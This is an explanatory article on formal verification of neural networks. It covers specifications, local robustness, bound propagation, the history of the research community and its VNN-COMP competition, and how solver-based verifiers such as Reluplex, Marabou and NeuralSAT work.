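# The academic neural network verification community: its laboratories, tools and competitions

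## What does a neural network verifier prove?

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that aims to prove that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. It takes a network and a precise statement about it, and returns a proof of the statement, an input on which the statement fails, or no answer. Most verifiers come from university groups, which have compared them since 2020 in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

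Neural networks are usually evaluated by running them on a test set and counting the errors. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the early methods, explains that this falls short of proof because the number of possible inputs is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample can still fail in a new situation or under deliberate attack.

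### Networks as functions

For the purposes of verification, a network is a function N that turns one list of numbers into another. Training has finished, and the weights are constants. The function is a chain of layers, and each layer takes the values z from the layer before it, forms the weighted sums Wz + b, and applies an activation function to every sum. The activation function that matters most in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

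ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Both halves of its graph are straight lines, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear formula within each one.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

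h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

The input (1, 0) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so y = 2. The input (0, 1) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so y = 1. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Where both ReLUs are on, x2 cancels and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. Where only one is on, y equals x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. Where neither is on, y = 0. The maximum is therefore 2, reached at (1, 0), so the statement holds.

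Two ReLUs gave four cases, and 300 could give as many as 2³⁰⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Properties and counterexamples

"Whenever x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], y is at most 2.5" is an example of a property, also called a specification. It has a condition φ on the input (the precondition) and a condition ψ on the output (the postcondition). Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the general form:

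for every x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ

A counterexample is an input that satisfies φ while the network's output violates ψ. The property y ≤ 2.5 has no counterexample, but y ≤ 1.5 has many, including (1, 0).

A property with more at stake comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues studied a prototype made of 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Albarghouthi (2021) describes one property in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Its precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the aircraft itself is fast. Its postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict"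 stays below 1,500, which limits how strongly the network can disfavor that advisory.

Properties like this one need an expert who knows the application. The property that researchers have studied most, according to Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, needs hardly any such knowledge. It is robustness, usually in its local form: a classifier's answer should stay the same for every input close to a given one. Take an input x to which the network assigns class t, and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if

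for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t

Here N(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so all the pixels in an image may change at once, each up or down by at most ε. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the allowed images form a box in 784 dimensions.

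A proof of local robustness covers only the inputs near one point. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one of the ACAS Xu networks. Around one point, they found an input within distance 0.05 that changed the advisory, and proved that none exists within 0.025. Around another, they proved robustness out to 0.1, the largest distance they tried. A network can also be locally robust at an input it misclassifies, for example if it labels a handwritten 7 as a 1 and gives every other input in the box the same label.

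A verifier cannot prove that a network recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat to put in the postcondition. Albarghouthi concludes that verification is limited to partial properties that people can write down, and sides with researchers who think that finding the right properties is harder than proving them.

### Why "unsat" is the good answer

Verifiers do not receive the property in the form given above. They receive its negation, a description of a counterexample:

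there is an x that satisfies φ and for which N(x) violates ψ

For the small network, this query consists of the constraints −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y > 2.5. The answer "sat", short for satisfiable, means that some input meets all the constraints, so a counterexample exists and the property is false. "Unsat" means that no input does, so the property holds. Brix and colleagues took this convention from the older community that builds solvers for logical formulas. It seems backwards at first, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still treat every specification file as the definition of a counterexample. For local robustness, the definition contains several alternatives. A classifier with ten classes can fail in nine ways, one for each wrong class whose score might reach that of t, and any one of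 them is enough for "sat".

A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than an "unsat" answer. It is a list of numbers, and anyone with the network can feed it in and look at the output. With "unsat", the user has to trust the program unless it also writes out its proof in a checkable form.

### What testing leaves open

The same asymmetry explains why testing can refute a property but never prove one. A test evaluates the network at one point. An output that violates ψ shows that the property is false, but one that satisfies ψ shows only that ψ holds at that point. On the small network, a million random inputs would all give values of y no greater than 2, but infinitely many inputs would remain untested.

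Adversarial attacks are a more directed kind of test. A typical attack, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, pulling it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. Attacks find counterexamples that random sampling would almost never hit, and many verifiers run one first because it is quick. But an attack can get stuck, and Brix and colleagues point out that its failure to find a counterexample does not imply that the property holds.

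Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that networks with continuous inputs contain no faults. One property they checked required a network to answer either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Their verifier, Reluplex, found an input for which the network gave a different answer. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, so verification only confirmed it. The proofs are a better argument for the method. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the intruder directly ahead, which no number of simulated flights could have established.

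### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query of the kind it accepts. Liu and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound.

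A complete method such as Reluplex can need a lot of time to reach an answer. Reluplex proved the property about distant, slow intruders for 41 of the 45 networks, in about four and a half days of computing. It timed out on the other four, which is no more useful to the user than an "unknown" result.

Two entries in the 2026 competition each lack one of the two qualities. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, first tries an attack and then computes limits on the network's outputs. It answers "unsat" if the limits are tight enough to rule out a violation and "unknown" otherwise, so it is incomplete by design. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, evaluates the network at many well-spread inputs, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and answers "unsat" if the resulting range contains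 no violation. This range is never too large, but it can be too small because the search can miss a narrow peak between the inputs it tries. Das therefore describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox's method would very likely give the right answer on the small network, but it would give the same answer if the network had a spike that the search missed.

Even when a verification method is sound in theory, its proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers often treat networks as functions on exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded floating-point arithmetic.

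### Interval bounds, and why they are loose

How can a program prove anything about infinitely many inputs? The simplest way is to push ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one quantity lies in [a, b] and another in [c, d]. Then:

- their sum lies in [a + c, b + d];
- their difference lies in [a − d, b − c];
- the ReLU of a quantity in [a, b] lies in [max(0, a), max(0, b)], because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

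Each rule yields a range that contains every value the quantity can take, so applying the rules in sequence yields a range that contains every possible output. The procedure is therefore sound. It also needs very little computation, roughly as much as running the network with two numbers per neuron instead of one. Computing limits layer by layer like this is called bound propagation, and intervals are its crudest form.

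On the small network, the procedure takes three steps. Both sums lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], and therefore y lies in [0, 4].

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

The upper limit of 4 is above 2.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The same limit would prove y ≤ 4, but it is too loose to show that y ≤ 2.5 is true or that y ≤ 1.5 is false.

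Every row of the table is exact except the last. For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 2. No input can do this, because h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The separate ranges, both [0, 2], don't capture that h1 and h2 depend on the same x2. Albarghouthi calls intervals "non-relational" for this reason and gives a simpler example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but it gets the bounds [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1].

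The error compounds with depth, since every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread a verifier's work over two graphics processors by replacing its tighter limits on some of the inner neurons with interval bounds. In networks with layers of 256 neurons, this moved the lower bounds on the outputs by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The looser bounds were still sound, but bounds that wide will rarely prove anything.

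One remedy is to cut the input set into pieces and treat each piece separately. If x2 lies in a slice of width w, the interval rules bound y by 2 + w, so four slices of width 0.5 each give a bound of 2.5, which proves the property. This works with two inputs, but for the digit with 784 pixels, halving the range of every pixel produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Practical verifiers therefore have to cut sparingly and use bounds that preserve some of the relations between neurons.

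The collision avoidance networks are typical of the networks that researchers first wanted to verify. Engineers were considering using them, at under 3 megabytes, to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers also wanted guarantees for networks that steer robots and other machines, where the property is usually a safety limit, and for image classifiers, where it is usually local robustness. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 still include all of these, and range from the ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

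## How did a research community form around the problem after 2017?

A few researchers were trying to verify neural networks well before the collision avoidance proofs, on much smaller networks. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa started from the observation that industry used neural networks almost only where safety requirements were lowest, because nobody had an effective way to rule out dangerous outputs. They presented their tool, NEVER, at the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference in formal methods, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs and circuits correct.

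### Before 2017

Pulina and Tacchella's test network had three hidden neurons and estimated the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. In all 141 training examples the hand was within 0.35 metres of the centre, and they wanted to know whether the network could ever output a position outside that range.

The neurons used a smooth, S-shaped activation function, and there is no general procedure for answering questions about such functions exactly. NEVER therefore enclosed the curve in a row of boxes and passed the boxed version to a solver, HySAT. If the boxed network stayed within the limits, so did the real one. If HySAT found a violation, NEVER ran the real network on that input. When the real network did not reproduce the violation, NEVER made the boxes narrower and tried again. It found that the network could output a position more than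 0.55 metres from the centre, and it proved in 11 rounds and about six seconds that the output never went beyond 0.575 metres.

The paper was still an isolated one six years later. In September 2016 a computer scientist searched for recent work on the subject and reported, in the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), that this was the first relevant paper to turn up in the software verification literature. The post also raised a good objection, which was that an engineer who needs an output to stay within a range can simply clip it, without a proof. It was also unclear to the blogger what "safe" would mean for a classifier, whose output is a label. The blogger's best guess was "local safety", a property from Pulina and Tacchella's next paper that requires inputs close to a training example to get outputs close to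 that example's.

This is nearly the same as local robustness, which mattered in practice by 2016 because Christian Szegedy and colleagues had discovered adversarial examples in 2013. These are inputs that a network gets wrong after a change so small that a person may not notice it. Brix and colleagues still begin with adversarial examples when they explain why safety-critical networks need mathematical analysis.

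### The papers of 2017

Several verification papers then appeared within months of each other. The 2017 CAV proceedings contain both Reluplex and a paper on the safety of image classifiers by Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and two colleagues. Rüdiger Ehlers published a method for piecewise linear networks the same year at ATVA, a smaller verification conference. Brix and colleagues cite these three papers and one from 2018 as examples of the methods researchers have developed since.

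Adversarial examples probably explain part of the timing, because they gave researchers a property that anyone could state for any classifier. Networks had also begun to use ReLUs, which a solver can represent exactly as two straight lines, whereas Pulina and Tacchella had to approximate the S-shaped curve in their network. ACAS Xu then provided an application whose engineers wanted proofs. Each of its networks had 300 ReLUs, a hundred times as many hidden neurons as the robot arm's network.

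Researchers in machine learning and formal methods would have to cooperate, but they had little shared vocabulary. In late August 2017, Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars, brought about 40 people together for Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Formal Methods* (2017). According to Dagstuhl, the organisers scheduled tutorials to give them a common vocabulary. At a second seminar in March 2018, Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces* (2018), the participants drew up a list of great challenges for the two fields, with the safety verification of deep neural networks first.

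### Thessaloniki, Stanford, New York

The Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS), which became the community's main meeting and later took place alongside CAV, began a month later. The first workshop was part of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that met in Thessaloniki in 2018. It was on 20 April according to the programme of ETAPS (2018), but on 21 April according to FoMLAS's *Call for Papers*. Its organisers were Chih-Hong Cheng of fortiss, a Bavarian research institute, and Indranil Saha of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. Ehlers and Huang were on the programme committee. The main concern was self-driving cars, and the call raised the questions of whether anyone could predict what a learned component would do next and who would be to blame after an accident.

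In June 2018, Clark Barrett of Stanford University, a co-author of Reluplex, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London emailed colleagues to ask who would come to a one-day symposium on the verification of neural networks (Lomuscio, 2018, *AAAI Symposium on verification of neural networks*). They were concerned that researchers were publishing results separately in formal verification, security, systems and AI, and they hoped to form one community across all four fields.

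The three-day symposium was held at Stanford from 25 to 27 March 2019, as part of the spring symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The programme on the website of AAAI (2019) lists 18 contributed talks and two invited ones, by Suman Jana of Columbia University and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of DeepMind. Guy Katz, Barrett and their colleagues presented Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Huan Zhang, who would later co-lead the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, co-authored another talk in the same session. Tacchella, nine years after NEVER, gave a talk called "There is plenty of room at the bottom".

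Participants spent the last hour discussing benchmark formats. Every group was testing its own tool on its own problems, so Tacchella and Barrett agreed to lead an effort to collect shared problems in a standard format. Barrett opened a mailing list three weeks later.

In July 2019, FoMLAS moved to CAV in New York, with Katz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Nina Narodytska of VMware Research as its new chairs. The committee listed in Katz's call for papers, *CFP: 2nd Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), was almost the same as the Stanford symposium's. Seven of the eight people named as chairs or committee members in AAAI's call for the symposium helped to run FoMLAS four months later. Only Cheng remained from the Thessaloniki team.

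### The competition and SAIV

Before VNN-COMP began, ARCH-COMP, an older friendly competition for tools that verify computer-controlled physical systems, added a category for neural network controllers in 2019. Three tools competed on five problems. Two of them, Sherlock and Verisig, had been on the Stanford programme the month before.

VNN-COMP covers neural networks alone, without the machines they might control. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University sent out the first call in February 2020. The results were due at the VNN20 workshop in Los Angeles on 19 July, the day before FoMLAS at the same conference. By the end of March, Johnson expected the pandemic to move the workshop online (*VNN20 Call for Papers and Benchmarks*, Johnson, 2020). In 2021 the competition became part of FoMLAS, where Bak, Liu and Johnson reported the second round's results on 19 July (*The Second International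 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). The 2022 results also came out at FoMLAS, which that year was part of the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), a joint meeting of CAV and several logic conferences.

Zhang advertised a workshop on the security and reliability of machine learning at ATVA in October 2021. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, included workshops on the formal verification of machine learning in 2022 and 2023.

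In 2024 FoMLAS became the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), and its meetings have since been numbered in two ways. SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) announces the meeting in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026 as the ninth, while the volume of papers from that meeting, *AI Verification*, calls it the third. The larger number counts six FoMLAS workshops from 2018 to 2023 and three symposia, and does not match the number of proceedings volumes. Katz was already using this count in April 2024, when he invited papers for the "7th" symposium, although no earlier meeting had used the name. The smaller number counts only the meetings called SAIV. The 2025 meeting in Zagreb was the second of these, and is numbered that way on the volume containing Giacobbe and Lukina's *Preface* (2026).

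The VNN-COMP website advertises "8 years running", although the 2026 contest was the seventh. The count includes the Stanford symposium, which the site lists as the event that laid the foundation for the competition.

### The same people

The organisers of the early meetings also built many of the tools. The table tracks six researchers from the two 2019 meetings to the 2021 competition.

| Researcher | Stanford symposium, March 2019 | FoMLAS, July 2019 | VNN-COMP 2021 |
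|---|---|---|---|
| Clark Barrett (Stanford) | co-chair | committee | Marabou team |
| Alessio Lomuscio (Imperial College London) | co-chair | committee | VeriNet team |
| Guy Katz (Hebrew University) | committee | co-chair | Marabou team |
| Martin Vechev (ETH Zurich) | committee | committee | ERAN team |
| Suman Jana (Columbia) | invited speaker | committee | α,β-CROWN team |
| Taylor Johnson (Vanderbilt) | co-author of two talks | committee | organiser and NNV team |

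α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and VeriNet came second. ERAN and OVAL, a tool from the University of Oxford, competed for third place, and the order depended on details of the scoring. So the first two places went to teams with a member on the FoMLAS committee of 2019, and the third possibly did too. That is unsurprising in a field where the committees consisted largely of people who wrote verifiers. It does mean that the same groups wrote the tools, chose the workshop papers and competed against each other.

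The organisers of the 2021 contest had tools from their own universities in it as well. Stanley Bak's Stony Brook University entered nnenum, Johnson's Vanderbilt entered NNV, and Changliu Liu's Carnegie Mellon entered NV.jl with Northeastern University. They finished eighth, ninth and tenth out of twelve, so if there was a home advantage, it didn't help much. (Carnegie Mellon also had people on the winning team, though Liu was not one of them.)

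Bak and Johnson have stayed with the competition throughout, co-writing all five of its reports from 2021 to 2025 and serving as general chairs in 2026. The 2021 report has three authors and the 2025 report has eleven, including Christopher Brix, who joined in 2022, and Haoze Wu, who had competed with Marabou in 2021. The symposium depends less on its founders. Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina edited the 2025 proceedings, and Guy Avni of the University of Haifa and Christian Schilling of Aalborg University chaired the 2026 meeting. None of the four was on the 2018 or 2019 committees.

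### How large is the community?

The 2026 symposium received 34 submissions and accepted 17 full papers and 4 short papers about competition entries. This is tiny by the standards of machine learning, but SAIV receives only part of the field's work. According to its call for papers, research on the subject is scattered over many conferences, and SAIV invites researchers to present work that they are publishing elsewhere. Barrett and Lomuscio complained about the same problem in 2018. The community now has a meeting place, but it still publishes much of its work in other venues.

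Participation in the competition is a second measure. Eight teams took part in 2020. In 2021, 15 tools registered and 12 competed (Brix and colleagues also give 13 in one place, but list 12). In 2022, 18 registered but only 11 competed. Brix and colleagues read the registrations as a sign of growing interest, and suspect that some of the teams that dropped out were put off by the work of supporting so many kinds of problem.

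Of the 19 tools that took part in the first three years, only nnenum and VeriNet competed every time, and nine competed just once. Some of this turnover happened within the same laboratory. ETH Zurich, for example, entered ERAN in the first two years and MN-BAB in the third. Some teams were also so small that a tool could easily be lost when one developer graduated. Bak and colleagues list nine people for α,β-CROWN and eight for Marabou in 2021, but only two each for VeriNet, NNV and Stanford's RPM.

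Mailing-list traffic is a poor measure of the field's activity because the competitors talk elsewhere. The introductory message on one list, *vnn-comp*, says that the main discussion is on GitHub, the software-sharing site, and that the list is for people who miss the notifications. Barrett opened a separate list, *vnn-list*, after Stanford. It had 27 threads by February 2026, or about four a year, which would suggest an even smaller field. Johnson started eight of the threads and Katz five. Eleven concern the competition, and very few contain a technical question.

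Teaching material appeared early for a field of this size. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey that starts from Pulina and Tacchella's paper, came out in May 2018. Liu and colleagues presented their own survey at Stanford the following spring. By early 2020, Vanderbilt University had a course called *Machine Learning Verification*, in which students read the Reluplex and Marabou papers in the third week. Albarghouthi's textbook followed in 2021, four years after Reluplex.

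The organisers are still recruiting. In January 2026 they ran a four-hour session at the AAAI conference in Singapore, half of it practical, to teach newcomers how to propose a benchmark or enter a tool. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) told prospective entrants that they could take part remotely instead of travelling to Lisbon, and offered them the chance to publish a short paper in the symposium's proceedings. The organisers borrowed the idea of short papers from SV-COMP, the corresponding competition for ordinary software.

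## How do Marabou and other solver-based verifiers work?

Several of the oldest verifiers treat verification as constraint solving: they write the network and the negated property as one list of numerical constraints and search for values that meet all of them. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues built the best known of these tools, Reluplex, at Stanford in 2017. Its successor, Marabou, comes from Barrett's group at Stanford and the group that Katz later started at the Hebrew University. ThanhVu Nguyen's group at George Mason University developed another solver-based verifier, NeuralSAT, with Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia.

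Most of the constraints are easy to solve. The weighted sums are linear equations, the limits on inputs and outputs are usually linear inequalities, and linear programming solves large systems of both quickly. The ReLUs make the problem hard because each one follows one linear formula when it is on and another when it is off.

### Checking every case

The obvious remedy is to fix each ReLU as on or off and solve the remaining linear problem for every combination. For the small network from the first section, y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2), the largest values of y in the four combinations are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the query y > 2.5 is "unsat".

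Each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases, so twenty ReLUs give about a million. Many of these cases cannot occur for any input, but a solver has to determine which ones.

General-purpose solvers can do this in principle. An SMT solver decides logical formulas containing arithmetic by combining a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for the arithmetic. "This ReLU is on" is one such choice. Katz and colleagues gave four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, eight easy queries about two ACAS Xu networks, all with the answer "sat", and a limit of four hours per query. Two of the SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three within about a second and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

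### Why the problem is NP-complete

Any method is likely to struggle because the problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. The easy part of the proof is that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. For the other part, they showed that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a logic problem long known to be NP-complete.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 then becomes

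c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and c = 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and c = 0. The network adds up the values of c for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal n. The total can equal n exactly when some choice of variable values satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has found an algorithm that does.

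This sketch assumes that the inputs are 0 or 1. If the inputs can be any real number between 0 and 1, each needs one more ReLU to restrict it to those two values. The added constraint is x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

The result concerns the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks that encode logic puzzles, and Reluplex's designers were counting on that.

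### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a value. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits. Simplex picks an out-of-range variable and moves it back into range, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If this pushes another variable out of range, simplex corrects that one next. If a variable is out of range and no other variable has room to move in a direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

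Katz and colleagues added the ReLUs by giving each one two variables, b for its input sum and f for its output. During the search, the algorithm allows f to differ from max(0, b) and repairs such mismatches much as it repairs out-of-range values.

In one possible run, the solver looks for an input to the small network that gives y ≥ 1.5. The equations are b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2 and y = f1 + f2.

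| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y too small |
| Raise f1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | first ReLU |
| Raise b1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 too large, second ReLU |
| Lower x1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | second ReLU |
| Raise f2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

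The run ends with the input (1, 0.5), where y = 2, and it never had to consider separate cases.

Repairs can also undo each other. If the last step had held y at 1.5, f1 would have dropped to 1 and the first ReLU would have been wrong again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the problem in two when the count reaches five, a threshold that worked well in trials. One half has b ≥ 0 and the other has b ≤ 0. The splits guarantee that the search ends, because once every ReLU is fixed, the problem is an ordinary linear program.

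Reluplex also avoids splits by tightening the limits on variables during the search. For example, in the query y ≥ 2.5 on the small network, neither f1 nor f2 can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5 for their sum to reach 2.5. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so both are on, and then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. The solver can therefore return "unsat" without checking the four cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the tighter limits to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

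### The ACAS Xu experiment

Two of the Reluplex paper's five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on compressing the collision avoidance table into neural networks, so the team already had a real application. They checked ten properties. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex gave the stated answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 proven, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
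| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proven, 35 violated | 8 minutes, 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proven | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proven | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proven | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proven | 50 hours |
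| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proven | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 proven | 5.5 hours |

Verification time seems to depend heavily on the size of the input region. Properties 3 and 4 confine the intruder to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and took two days on a single network. Property 7 allows every angle and almost every distance, and it timed out. The local robustness tests are cleaner evidence because only the size of the box changes. Around one of the five test points, a proof for a box of radius 0.01 took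 6 seconds, and a proof for radius 0.1 took about four hours.

Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. The property therefore needed correcting, which fits Albarghouthi's view that finding the right property is often the harder task.

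They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, but this worked only on small networks. It requires two copies of the network in a single query, one for the original input and one for the altered input, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

### Marabou

The first version of Marabou, released in 2019, was a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. It accepted only ReLU and max functions. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that replaces much of that design, including the repair procedure.

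The new default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up how far each ReLU is from being correct and tries to reduce the total to zero. In the run above, the total is 1.5 after the first step, because f1 is 1.5 and b1 is still 0. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time and may break another, whereas DeepSoI evaluates each change by its effect on all of them. If DeepSoI stops making progress, it splits on the ReLU with the most influence on the total.

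Marabou 2.0 also computes limits on neuron values layer by layer through the whole network, which the 2019 version did only in part. It repeats this after every split, by default with a method that the ERAN and α,β-CROWN teams developed, and passes the tighter limits to the solver. Users can spread a query over several processors, either by dividing the input region or by running the same search with different random seeds. Marabou 2.0 can produce a proof of an "unsat" answer for a separate program to check.

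Wu and colleagues compared the new version of Marabou with an early one on 745 instances. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The instances came from published applications of Marabou, so they probably reflect its users' needs better than a random sample would.

The best argument for the constraint-solving approach is the range of properties it can check. A query can include anything the user can write as a supported constraint, and a property can involve multiple runs or multiple networks. In one project, researchers checked whether a robot's navigation network could send it round in a loop forever. They chained k copies of the network, one for each time step, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found such loops where gradient-based searches had found none,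 and the researchers also observed them on a real robot. Another team checked whether users of Decima, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, could get their jobs run earlier by misstating the resources they needed. For most of the job profiles examined, Marabou proved that they could not, but it found exceptions.

Its main weakness is scale. Simplex-style search does not benefit from GPUs as readily as bound propagation does, and in 2024 Marabou's developers were still planning to add GPU support. Researchers in Jerusalem continue to work on the bounds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds limits that involve several neurons at once. In the small network, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would be such a limit, which separate intervals for h1 and h2 cannot express. Computing these limits for every neuron would be slow, so the method selects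 a few, using the same rules it uses to choose where to split. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on handwritten digits and took 17% less time.

### How NeuralSAT learns from failed branches

When a solver has fixed some ReLUs and reaches a contradiction, it has to go back and try something else. It can also record the reason for the contradiction, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. Solvers for pure logic have used this technique since the 1990s and owe much of their speed to it.

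Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, applied conflict-driven clause learning to neural networks with NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether it is on or off. It sets one variable, works out what follows, and uses linear programming and bound propagation to check whether a counterexample is still possible. For example, it might turn neuron 5 off in its third decision and neuron 1 on in its sixth, then reach a contradiction. By tracing the implications backwards, it may find that these two settings alone caused the contradiction. If so, it adds the clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 5 is on" and jumps back to the third decision. Neuron 5 is still off there, so the clause forces neuron 1 off. The clause also rules out the same combination in the rest of the search.

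Reluplex could already undo several splits at once when a contradiction came from an early split. But Duong and colleagues argue that it gave up the benefit of clause learning by handling ReLUs inside the arithmetic part of the solver, where the logical part could not access them. They add that Marabou does not use clause learning either.

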